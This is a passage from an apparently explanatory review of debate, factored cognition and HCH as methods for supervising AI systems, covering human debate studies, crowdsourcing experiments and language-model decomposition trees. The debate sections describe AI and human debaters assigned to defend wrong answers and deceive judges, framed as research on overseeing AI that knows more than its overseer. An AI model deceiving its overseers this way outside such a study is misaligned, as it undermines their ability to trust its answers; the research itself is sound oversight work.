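Researchers at New York University and elsewhere tested debate on easier material, with larger samples and a clear answer key. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, the same limit as in most of Ought's Mosaic sessions. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and both arguments.

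About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the study's tests for being tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations the writers chose seem to have helped people in a short session, but the writers' arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

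One possible reason was that the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a rebuttal to each argument. They also kept only the better-performing half of 32 trial judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain, and in one version the scoring strongly encouraged them to do so unless they were at least 75% sure. Arguments and rebuttals made no significant difference in either version.

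*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. The judges never saw the story being debated. The debaters, most of them from a university debate team, had read it and could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by software. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could ask questions, and decided whether to continue. For comparison, other sessions used "consultancy", in which a judge questions a single adviser who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

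Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The studies differed in several ways that could explain why only this one found a benefit:

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | up to 5 minutes | quotations only |
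| Exchange | one argument per side | argument and rebuttal | until the judge stops |
| Judge can ask questions | no | no | yes |
| Compared with | quotations, no arguments | quotations, no arguments | one unreliable adviser |
| Correct with debate | 71.7% | 72.2% | 84% |
| Correct in comparison | 73.3% | 74.8% | 74% |

(The two-turn figures are for the final judgments, with only a weak incentive to abstain.)

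The row on comparisons matters most. Both earlier studies tested whether arguments help a judge who can also look at the evidence, while the later one tested whether a second expert helps a judge who depends entirely on experts. A second expert could help in the later setting even if arguments added nothing in the earlier one. The later setting is closer to the problem of supervising an AI system that knows far more than its overseer, but its baseline was easier to beat because half of the lone advisers were trying to deceive the judge.

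The most encouraging result for factored cognition is how little of the story the judges needed to see, an average of 3.5% in debates. At 240 words a minute, 5,000 words take about 21 minutes to read, while the average session, at about 1,000 words, takes about four. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest accuracy anyone could expect on these questions was about 92.5%, because some had doubtful answers. The judges came fairly close, but they relied on two debaters who had each read the whole story, so the study divided the work of checking an answer but not of finding one.

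The judges' stated probabilities were less impressive. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50–50 at the start would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, partly because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. An overseer who acted on these probabilities would have gained little from debate and lost from consultancy.

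In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater did not use important evidence, and in 33% the judge stopped too early. More practice might correct both problems. Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, probably because a quotation could often settle a dispute about a short story. The dishonest debaters may also have missed their best strategies. When OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 replaced the experts, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. Because GPT-4 was bad at lying, judges did better when the AI adviser was defending the wrong answer.

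### Recent studies

Stronger AI debaters have since made it possible to test debate on subjects about which people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 factual claims about COVID-19 and reported that debate helped judges with differing prior beliefs assess them.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder comparison, "open consultancy", in which people talk to a strong model that has not been told to defend a particular answer. In two studies, none of the assisted methods did better overall than open consultancy. According to the paper, its authors knew of no published test in which any such protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. These methods have little room to improve on a model that is usually right and not trying to deceive, so the result is better evidence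 of how useful they are now than of how they would perform against a capable liar.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no text hidden from the judges, so their advantage was general knowledge and skill. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

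Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the final figure represents only 53 of 92 judges, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. That range includes the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from judges abandoning a false belief without learning which answer was true.

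Accuracy improved more when judges' individual verdicts were combined. When Carro and colleagues grouped the verdicts and weighted each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, small groups of judges discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

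## Studies of crowd work and group problem-solving

Crowd work researchers have spent years testing people who see only a small part of a task, unlike the debaters, who had read in full the short stories they argued about. The researchers usually hired strangers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small paid jobs. A typical job took a few seconds to a few minutes.

### An article in 36 pieces

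In 2011 Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a system called CrowdForge and used it to produce five short encyclopedia articles about New York City. For each article, one worker wrote an outline. Under each heading, several others each supplied one fact and its source, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. CrowdForge then joined the paragraphs. An average article took 36 jobs and cost $3.26.

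For comparison, eight people each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. Other workers, 15 per article, rated all the articles on a five-point scale. The articles written by dividing the work averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75; a difference this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The Simple English Wikipedia entry got 3.95.

Equal pay makes this comparison fairer than most, but it doesn't guarantee equal effort. Someone paid three dollars for a whole article has a reason to stop early, and the solo articles were 40% shorter, so CrowdForge may have gotten more work per dollar. The same doubt applies to a table comparing family cars, which workers produced in 54 jobs for $3.70. The team couldn't get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money, but the task takes patience rather than unusual ability.

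One poor outline spoiled one of the five articles, because all the later workers followed it. Voting on outlines would have been one protection. Kittur's team tried another by giving a worker three outlines on the same subject and asking for a new one made only from their parts. Other workers preferred the merged outline to an original in 61% of comparisons. Seven of the 20 originals won 35% or less of their comparisons, but none of the 20 merged outlines did that badly. Merging takes four jobs instead of one, but it offers a way to correct mistakes in open-ended work, where answers rarely match closely enough to count votes.

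The team also tried to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a newspaper article. Workers failed when asked to read the paper and name its most important finding. Two professional journalists helped plan the article's parts, and the team repeatedly revised the tasks, for instance by showing workers only the abstract and a finished example based on another paper. The final process had 31 subtasks and 262 contributions, and cost about $100. Four reviewers gave the 16 opening paragraphs average scores between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. All 16 left out one of the paper's important findings, that nobody could predict well which songs would become popular. The paper's author said many professional reporters had missed it too.

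A later system from the same university, the Knowledge Accelerator, left the overall plan to a computer. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) describes how workers collected information from the web while a machine-learning program sorted it into topics, built the article's structure from them and assigned new jobs. The system answered 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, for about $100 each. Paid reviewers rated its answers significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results, except on travel.

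Well-known experts had written some of those pages, so the system may have met the best-expert standard on a few practical questions. But the reviewers compared its articles with single pages, even though each article could combine the best advice from many. Spice reports no comparison with one careful person given $100 worth of time to combine the advice.

### Sending the big picture back down

People sometimes can't judge one part without knowing the whole. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) used a 4,193-word detective story in which two police officers disagree about a man they left in a burning flat. One says his skin was warm, and the other says it was cold and he was already dead. At the end, the reader learns that the first officer had just been handling snow and the second had touched a hot wall. A worker who sees only the passage about the snow has no reason to think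 it matters.

The task was to rate the importance of the story's 29 passages. The system worked like this:

1. A worker reads four neighbouring passages, about 580 words in all, and summarises them. Four workers do this for each group of passages.
2. At the next level, workers vote for the best summaries and combine three groups into one. This continues until there is a summary of the whole story.
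3. Other workers then go back down the tree. Each reads the summaries on the path from the top to one node and rates the main event in each part below it from 1 to 7.
4. A program scales the ratings so that no part can count for more than the branch it belongs to. If the branch has a weight of 0.5 and a worker rates its parts 3, 3 and 6, they get weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

Verroios and Bernstein also tried this on a 104-minute film cut into 30 scenes, where a worker at the bottom of the tree watched about 14 minutes. They compared the ratings with those of four experienced freelancers who had watched the whole film. Other Mechanical Turk workers rated the scenes after watching either the whole film or only four scenes in a row.

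For selections of up to eight film scenes, the tree's agreement with the freelancers was three to four times that of workers who had seen only four scenes. At six scenes, its agreement didn't differ significantly from that of workers who had watched the whole film. For the story, workers who had read everything were significantly better than the tree at picking the top six passages, but their lead shrank to under five percentage points for eight or more. In the published example, the tree's top five passages included three of the freelancers' top five, one of them the snow passage.

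This is some of the best evidence that people who see only a small piece of a work can still judge that piece in context. Ought's judges might have learned from a summary passed down the tree that the "kids" in one film review were adults, but only if the people writing the summary had thought the characters' age worth mentioning. The top summary of the story was nearly enough by itself, but the film's left out too much, and workers did clearly better when they also had the summaries further down.

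The tree didn't beat people who had seen everything, and it cost more. It cost $70 for the story and $210 for the film, compared with $40 and $80 for workers who took in the whole. Verroios and Bernstein estimated the labour for a large input. If each summary combines b parts, the tree takes about

2 + 3/(b − 1)

times as much work as having the same number of people go through everything once. With b = 4 the factor is three, and it stays at three however long the input is. For this kind of task, then, the overhead is a constant, as Christiano hoped it would be for universality.

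The tree costs more but is faster. One person would need about 51 hours to watch 1,024 scenes of three minutes each. If each summary combines four parts, a tree would need five rounds of short sessions on the way up and one on the way down, since all the ratings can happen at once.

### Who divides the work

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, had the same person do all the pieces of a task, so that no context was lost in dividing it. Their 110 participants added up a ten-item receipt, sorted seven lines of numbers, or transcribed 30 seconds of speech. Each did the task both whole and in pieces, in a session of less than half an hour. To add up the receipt in pieces, for example, they saw one price at a time and entered a new running total.

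Working in pieces took longer overall, although not significantly so for transcription, where people tended to pause the recording anyway. But it led to fewer errors. For the receipt, the estimated chance of a wrong total fell from about 10% to 5%. If errors are independent, 5% corresponds to an error rate of about 0.5% for each of the ten additions. So splitting a task can make each step reliable enough to reduce errors overall, even though there are more steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people made fewer errors because they had to write down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads. But the researchers chose tasks with an obvious division and did the dividing themselves.

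In 2014, Thomas LaToza and colleagues tested CrowdCode, a system that divides programming into small jobs. It tracks how the parts of a program depend on one another, gives out jobs such as writing a function or a test, and creates new jobs when someone changes a part that other parts rely on. A crowd of 12 wrote 480 lines of code and 61 tests in 14.25 hours of combined work, or about 34 lines an hour. The trial had no comparison group, so it gives little evidence of how much dividing the work reduced productivity. Nobody had to take over an entire half-finished program, as players did in Ought's Relay.

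In all these studies, someone or something other than the workers did most of the dividing:

| Task | One worker's piece | What determined the pieces |
|---|---|---|
| New York articles | an outline, a fact or a paragraph | researchers chose the stages, a worker chose the headings |
| Web questions | a small part of the research | a computer program |
| Story and film | four passages or scenes, or a few summaries | the order of the text or film |
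| Receipts, sorting, transcription | one sum, comparison or clip | the researchers |
| Software | for example, one function or test | a computer program |

In HCH, the workers have to work out for themselves how to divide a question. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) measured how well ordinary people do this. They recruited 40 crowd workers for a survey of about 40 minutes and excluded one whose answers made no sense. The questions were like "Where was the 40th President of the United States born?", which requires identifying the president before looking up his birthplace.

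Participants answered 80.2% of such questions correctly when they had the relevant paragraphs and could work in any way they liked. Su and colleagues then tested the steps separately. Participants split the questions correctly 78.2% of the time, answered ready-made single questions correctly 84.1% of the time, and combined given answers correctly 97.3% of the time. They were worst at telling whether a question needed splitting, which they got right 67.9% of the time even though they had just worked through many examples. Guessing would have given 50%.

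These figures allow a rough estimate of what a tree of such people would achieve. If a question has two parts and every step has to succeed independently, the chance of a correct answer is

0.782 × 0.841² × 0.973 = 0.54,

well below the 80.2% for answering directly. The work would also take about three times as long, or five minutes instead of just over one and a half. The estimate is too pessimistic about accuracy, because the most common mistake in splitting was to leave out a final question that combines the answers, such as which of two dates is earlier. The person combining them would often see that without being told. Still, these questions were easy enough for one person, so splitting them had little to offer. The more worrying result for HCH is the 67.9%, because a worker who doesn't notice that a question has several parts won't pass any of them on.

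### When the plan has to change

Researchers at Stanford University divided work among experts instead of casual workers. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* reports that experts who worked through a sequence of linked tasks and handed over intermediate results needed half the work time of self-managed teams. The projects included design prototypes, courses and animated films. Each expert did a substantial piece of skilled work, so the arrangement is closer to a well-organised company than to factored cognition.

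In a 2017 study, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six teams, each of which had a web development project and a workflow fixed in advance. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often stopped people from changing the plan when the work required it. The researchers concluded that this may be a fundamental limit, since any sufficiently complex goal requires changes nobody can foresee. Bernstein went further in Stanford University's *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, saying that humanity's most important goals "cannot be predefined and cannot be broken down into thousands of independent parts".

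Unlike a fixed workflow, HCH lets a worker read an answer, drop the original plan and ask something else. Small jobs can also include planning. In Mechanical Novel, Mechanical Turk workers reflected on a draft story and chose a general goal for improving it, and others broke the goal down into specific changes. After the changes were made, the cycle began again. The stories were better than those from a process in which workers simply kept improving the text.

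This answers only part of the objection, because a change of plan often affects people in other branches. Suppose a programmer finds that the database can't store what the designer has assumed. In a team, the programmer tells the designer, but in weak HCH the news has to go up to a worker who sees both branches, and that worker has to understand why it matters and send out a new question.

### Groups against their best member

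Psychologists have long compared groups with individuals, and their strictest test compares a group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues ran this test in 2006 with a code-breaking puzzle. Ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, participants propose a sum in letters, such as A + D, receive the answer in letters and then test a guess about the code. They try to break the code in as few trials as possible.

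Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials to solve the puzzle than the best of the same number of people working alone, but pairs did not. Groups of five did no better than groups of three. The puzzle suits groups because when one member has a good idea, the others can easily see that it's right. For instance, the digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so adding all ten letters reveals the letters for 4 and 5 at once.

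Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested in 2021 whether the advantage of working in a group depends on the task's complexity. They asked 1,200 people to assign imaginary students to rooms in a way that maximized the students' satisfaction while obeying rules about who could live near whom. More students, rooms and rules made the task more complex. Everyone first worked alone, and then the researchers randomly assigned them to work either in groups of three or alone again.

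On complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest of three separate individuals and more efficient than the most efficient of them. This is encouraging for factored cognition, which is intended for hard problems. But the highest-scoring individuals still found better solutions than the groups, though the groups did better than the other individuals.

In both experiments, all members of a group could see the whole problem and talk to one another throughout. The results show that a group can outperform its best member under those conditions, but the experiments didn't test whether it still can when each person sees only one piece of the problem and answers with a short message.

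### Short contributions with a long memory

In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a many-dimensional grid. He asked people to post ideas early instead of developing them alone, and hoped that nobody would have to think very hard. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. This was the first success of the Polymath Project, which has since produced several other proofs.

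The project resembles factored cognition in the size of its contributions. The comments totaled about 170,000 words and averaged little more than 200 words each. But reading them all would take nearly 12 hours at 240 words a minute, and the leading contributors followed the discussion for weeks. They could recall a failed attempt from two weeks earlier when a new comment made it relevant. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists. The collaboration probably worked faster than any of them would have alone, but it isn't clear that it met the ample-time standard.

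Ten years earlier, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov had played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people voted on the World Team's moves, with about a day for each move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the game was much closer than it would have been against nearly any of his opponents alone. The World Team therefore easily passed the one-session standard but fell short of the best-expert standard.

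A chess position is easy to hand over because a newcomer can see the whole board at once, but the analysis behind it is harder to pass on. Most participants did little more than vote, while a few strong players analysed the game throughout and published recommendations. For much of the game, the voters followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the official advisers. Wikipedia has a similar division of labour, with a small core of editors who do much of the work and organise everyone else's. In each of these cases, thousands of small contributions may have been useful because a few people kept track of the whole. Nobody in a tree has that role, so its notes would have to serve the same purpose.

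### Improvement without understanding

Experiments with chains of people have had mixed results on whether passing notes helps a group solve problems beyond any one member. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked participants to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Each person had five attempts, then passed their last two designs and their speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

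The wheels got faster from one person to the next in the chain, but the participants' understanding of the physics did not improve. When the researchers showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, later participants did no better than earlier ones.

In other chains, people could also leave their successors a written theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't make the wheels faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and how they are balanced around it. People who received a theory about one of these factors tended to concentrate on it and learned less about the other.

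This supports Christiano's hope that work can progress without any one worker understanding all of it. It also suggests that such progress is more likely when workers can measure the result of each attempt. Every attempt with the wheel produced a speed, so a participant could keep the faster design without knowing why it was faster. Relay players had no such measure. They depended on their predecessors' explanations, and an incomplete explanation can mislead the next person as well as help them.

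### Untrained workers and the overseer's manual

William Saunders, who later led Ought's claim-tree study, argued that it is misleading to picture HCH as Mechanical Turk. He compared three versions of HCH. In the one that resembles Mechanical Turk, a worker called Bob receives a question, thinks briefly and asks others whatever seems sensible. In another, the "human" in HCH is just a table written by a research team led by Alice. It lists 100 million possible questions, with the subquestions for each and simple code for combining the answers.

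In the third version, which is between these two, Alice's team writes a manual on dividing questions, tests it on people like Bob and monitors how well they apply it. Saunders compared Bob, who stands in for a table too large to write down, to a translator. Nobody could list the German translation of every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them.

Saunders was concerned with safety. He thought Bob's good intentions gave too little reason to trust a very large tree, and that a careful design by Alice's team could give better reasons. The distinction matters just as much for ability. The participants in Su and colleagues' survey had only a page of instructions and a few examples, so their 67.9% is a poor guide to what people could do after months of training. Low pay and little commitment may also have held back many crowd workers, and neither is an assumption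 of HCH.

The successes fit Saunders's account fairly well, because in each case the researchers had in effect written a manual. CrowdForge's workers failed at science journalism until the researchers and two journalists redesigned the workers' jobs, and context trees worked because Verroios and Bernstein had found a procedure that suits any story. But each procedure covered one kind of task, and HCH's manual would have to work for questions its authors had never considered.

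A manual also can't contain facts that emerge only during the work. Bob can learn from it to ask whether anything else in a story affects his passage, but he won't learn about the snow unless another worker writes it down. The evidence on lost context and the effort of passing on information therefore applies to trained workers too, although they may lose less context.

One commenter asked whether the manual gives up part of what made HCH attractive. The hope was that HCH could learn to reason as people do, so that researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. With a table or a detailed manual, researchers seem to face that task again. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that a person with a manual can still notice a typo in a question and answer it sensibly, where a table would fail. He accepted that workers who see very little can notice and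 correct only a limited range of mistakes.

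## Trees built from language models

Experiments with people can't test very large trees, because every node takes up someone's time. Language models remove this limit. One model call, which sees only a limited piece of text, replaces one short human session, and only what the model writes carries over to the next call. Ought could only imagine a tree of a million sessions, but in 2025 a research team ran more than three million model calls to solve a single puzzle.

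*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) expresses the limit on what each call can see as a function, Π. If x is everything the system has written so far, Π(x) is the part the model can read at its next step. In a recursive system this part contains the current subproblem and the work on it, and only the answer goes back to the level above. The function has to satisfy

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x),

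which means that looking at the visible text a second time reveals nothing more. With Hugh in place of the model, this would be weak HCH.

### Early experiments

Christiano and his co-authors used algorithmic puzzles in 2018, and OpenAI later turned to books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise passages of a book, then to summarise the summaries until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the rest of the book. Readers who knew the book gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of 6 out of 7, which was roughly the average score for summaries written by people.

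After its human experiments, Ought turned to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert and colleagues had a person read through a model's steps, find the one that had gone wrong and divide it further. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, accuracy rose to 69%, from 38% with a method that divided the task less. Much of the gain came from the person's repeated improvements to how the task was divided.

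Splitting a question can also make it easier to see how a model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model answer subquestions in separate contexts and then combine the answers. When they tampered with the written reasoning, the final answer changed more often than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the model relied on what it had written. But the model also got fewer questions right with this method.

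### A million moves without a mistake

The largest experiment of this kind used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that try to write out all the moves at once usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate falls to zero.

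Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves, and gave each move to separate calls of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. The model receives the rules, the previous move and the position of every disk. It also receives a procedure: if the previous move wasn't of the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.
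2. The model writes the next move and the new position.
3. A program discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. More calls answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position goes to the next call.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers agree, and the errors are independent. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

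1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand. At that rate, the chance of completing the puzzle with one call per move is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. If the model is instead called repeatedly for each move until one answer leads by two votes, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

A lead of three votes takes at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. If each call were a ten-minute session, people would need about 262 working years. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra votes per move. The small model made about as few mistakes as more expensive reasoning models, and choosing it saved thousands of dollars.

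Voting takes little compute only because the pieces are so small. A call that had to write 10,000 moves in a row would get them all right about once in 22,000 tries, and the answers being voted on would rarely match.

Errors also have to be mostly independent. When the team ran the same 10,000 positions twice, no position had a mistake both times. In the full run, however, the first two answers were wrong at more positions than expected, and one position needed 18 votes. Several answers at that position mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a stack, for the top disk and put disk 13 on it. Long answers were a warning sign. In one, the model treated a disk underneath another as free to move, found three legal moves when there should have been one according to the instructions, and repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

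People supplied both the way to split the puzzle and the procedure for solving it. The team did this deliberately, to test whether models can carry out a plan without also testing whether they can find one, and noted that models often suggest the same procedure when asked. The puzzle is also exceptionally easy to pass from one worker to the next. Three short lists of disks contain everything the next worker needs, and it doesn't matter how the disks got there. Ought's Relay players, by contrast, inherited a stranger's half-finished program. The million-step result is therefore strong evidence for von Neumann's point that voting can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, but weak evidence that people or models can divide a problem nobody has divided before.

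In a smaller test, models did the splitting themselves. Some calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, with a rule for combining the results, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards HCH, although schools already teach methods for splitting up a multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues left open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or have splits that would take too much computation to find.

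### Letting the model choose the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave the model much more freedom. Their system stores a long text outside the model and at first shows the model only the text's length, a short opening passage and instructions for reading more. The model then writes a program that can search the text, cut it into pieces and call another model on each piece. The program stores the answers under names, which the model can use later without reading the answers in full. These names are similar to Ought's pointers, but one short program can send out thousands of subquestions.

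GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, wrote the programs, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered most of the subquestions. For comparison, the team also used Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One task was to classify the entries in a long list and combine the results. A harder version asked for every pair of entries that met some condition, and a third task asked questions about collections of computer code. The scores below are out of 100:

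| | Pairs, GPT-5 | List, GPT-5 | Code, GPT-5 | List, Qwen3-Coder | Code, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text given to the model | 0.1 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Text stored outside, no further calls | 43.9 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 66.0 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 56.5 | 66.0 | 26.0 | 54.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

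In the first column, the score rises with every added level, as Ought had hoped to find in its claim trees. GPT-5 could read the text in one go but couldn't keep track of all the pairs. The evidence is limited because there were only 20 questions of this type, and the rule for splitting them is obvious once someone thinks of going through the pairs.

Much of the improvement in the table came from storing the text outside the model and letting the model write programs, before any splitting. Qwen3-Coder did best on code when it made no further calls, and its score fell from 66 to 44 as levels were added. It often made syntax errors in its programs, and each additional call that could write a program was another chance to make one.

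Averages also hide large differences in cost. A pairs question cost $0.16 with GPT-5 alone and $0.39 with three levels of calls. Across the tasks, the typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the whole text, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find cost so much that the recursive average was higher.

A second test more directly examines Harth's suspicion that finding the split is most of the work. Zhang and colleagues gave a later model, GPT-5.2, long reasoning problems with interdependent parts. When the model could write programs and make calls, its score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics and 46.0% in computer science, higher than the model scored alone.

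The same model with the same tools did nearly six times as well in mathematics when people told it how to divide the work. The improvement in chess is harder to interpret, because the model working alone couldn't run programs, and a program can search through chess moves without dividing the thinking.

Models seem able to learn how to divide problems. Examples of successful splits improved GPT-5's first attempt at dividing the list task, even when they came from unrelated tasks. Training a small model on 1,000 recorded examples from other subjects raised its scores on the long-text tasks by a median of 28%. These results lend some support to Saunders's idea of a manual that workers can apply to questions its writers never saw, although the test questions were still about finding and combining information in long texts.

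### Teams and single agents

A team of models usually does more computation than one model, so comparing their results is as unfair as comparing those of ten people with those of one. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to control for this by giving teams and single agents (models that work through a task in steps and can use tools such as a search engine) the same overall computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

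Some teams had a coordinator who handed out work and combined the results, much like a tree with two levels. In others, the agents discussed the task with one another, or did both. The last type, independent teams, worked separately, and a final step joined their results without comparing them or taking a vote. The table gives each team's success rate relative to that of a single agent:

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
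|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Work at a command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but this average means little when the results vary so widely.

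Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. A coordinator then combines the three reports. In the video game Minecraft, a single agent can craft a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which takes a moment, and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The other two agents' messages used up part of the budget, and each step still had to wait for the one before.

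Kim and colleagues also reported that teams tend to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models succeeded 46.5% of the time alone and 79% with a coordinator. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became uncertain when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. Whether the work has parts that can be done separately seems to matter more.

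The same paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by errors in the agents' logs, and the first is less alarming than it sounds. Averaged over all the tasks, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. Coordinated teams did about as well as single agents.

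Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, made a stricter comparison. They limited the number of tokens that models could use for thinking before they answered. The questions required several facts in a row, like the question about the 40th president's birthplace that people had to split. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the accuracy was:

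| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Steps in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

The models hardly reasoned when limited to 100 tokens. At higher limits, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. The design closest to factored cognition, in which separate workers handled parallel subtasks, did worse than the single agent at every limit above 100 tokens.

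Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that one member of a team sends to another. Since the team writes M from C, the messages can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

The inequality is correct, but it applies to an ideal reader who uses everything in C. A real reader may do much better with less information in a more useful form. For example, the digits of RSA-2048 determine its two prime factors, but telling a reader the factors would still help enormously. The theorem shows that splitting can lose information, but not that this loss outweighs the benefit of having someone work on each part.

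Tran and Kiela tested the limits of their argument by damaging the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single agent still did better than a team working in sequence, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Adding sentences that were on topic but irrelevant reduced the single agent's lead without eliminating it.

They also looked at how each system failed. On one set of 1,175 questions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right 124 times, and only the team was right 72 times. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed. But on 23 of the 124 questions that only the team got wrong, the right answer appeared in its thinking and was missing from its final reply. The answer was lost when the work was handed over, which is the kind of loss that Harth and others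 expected in HCH.

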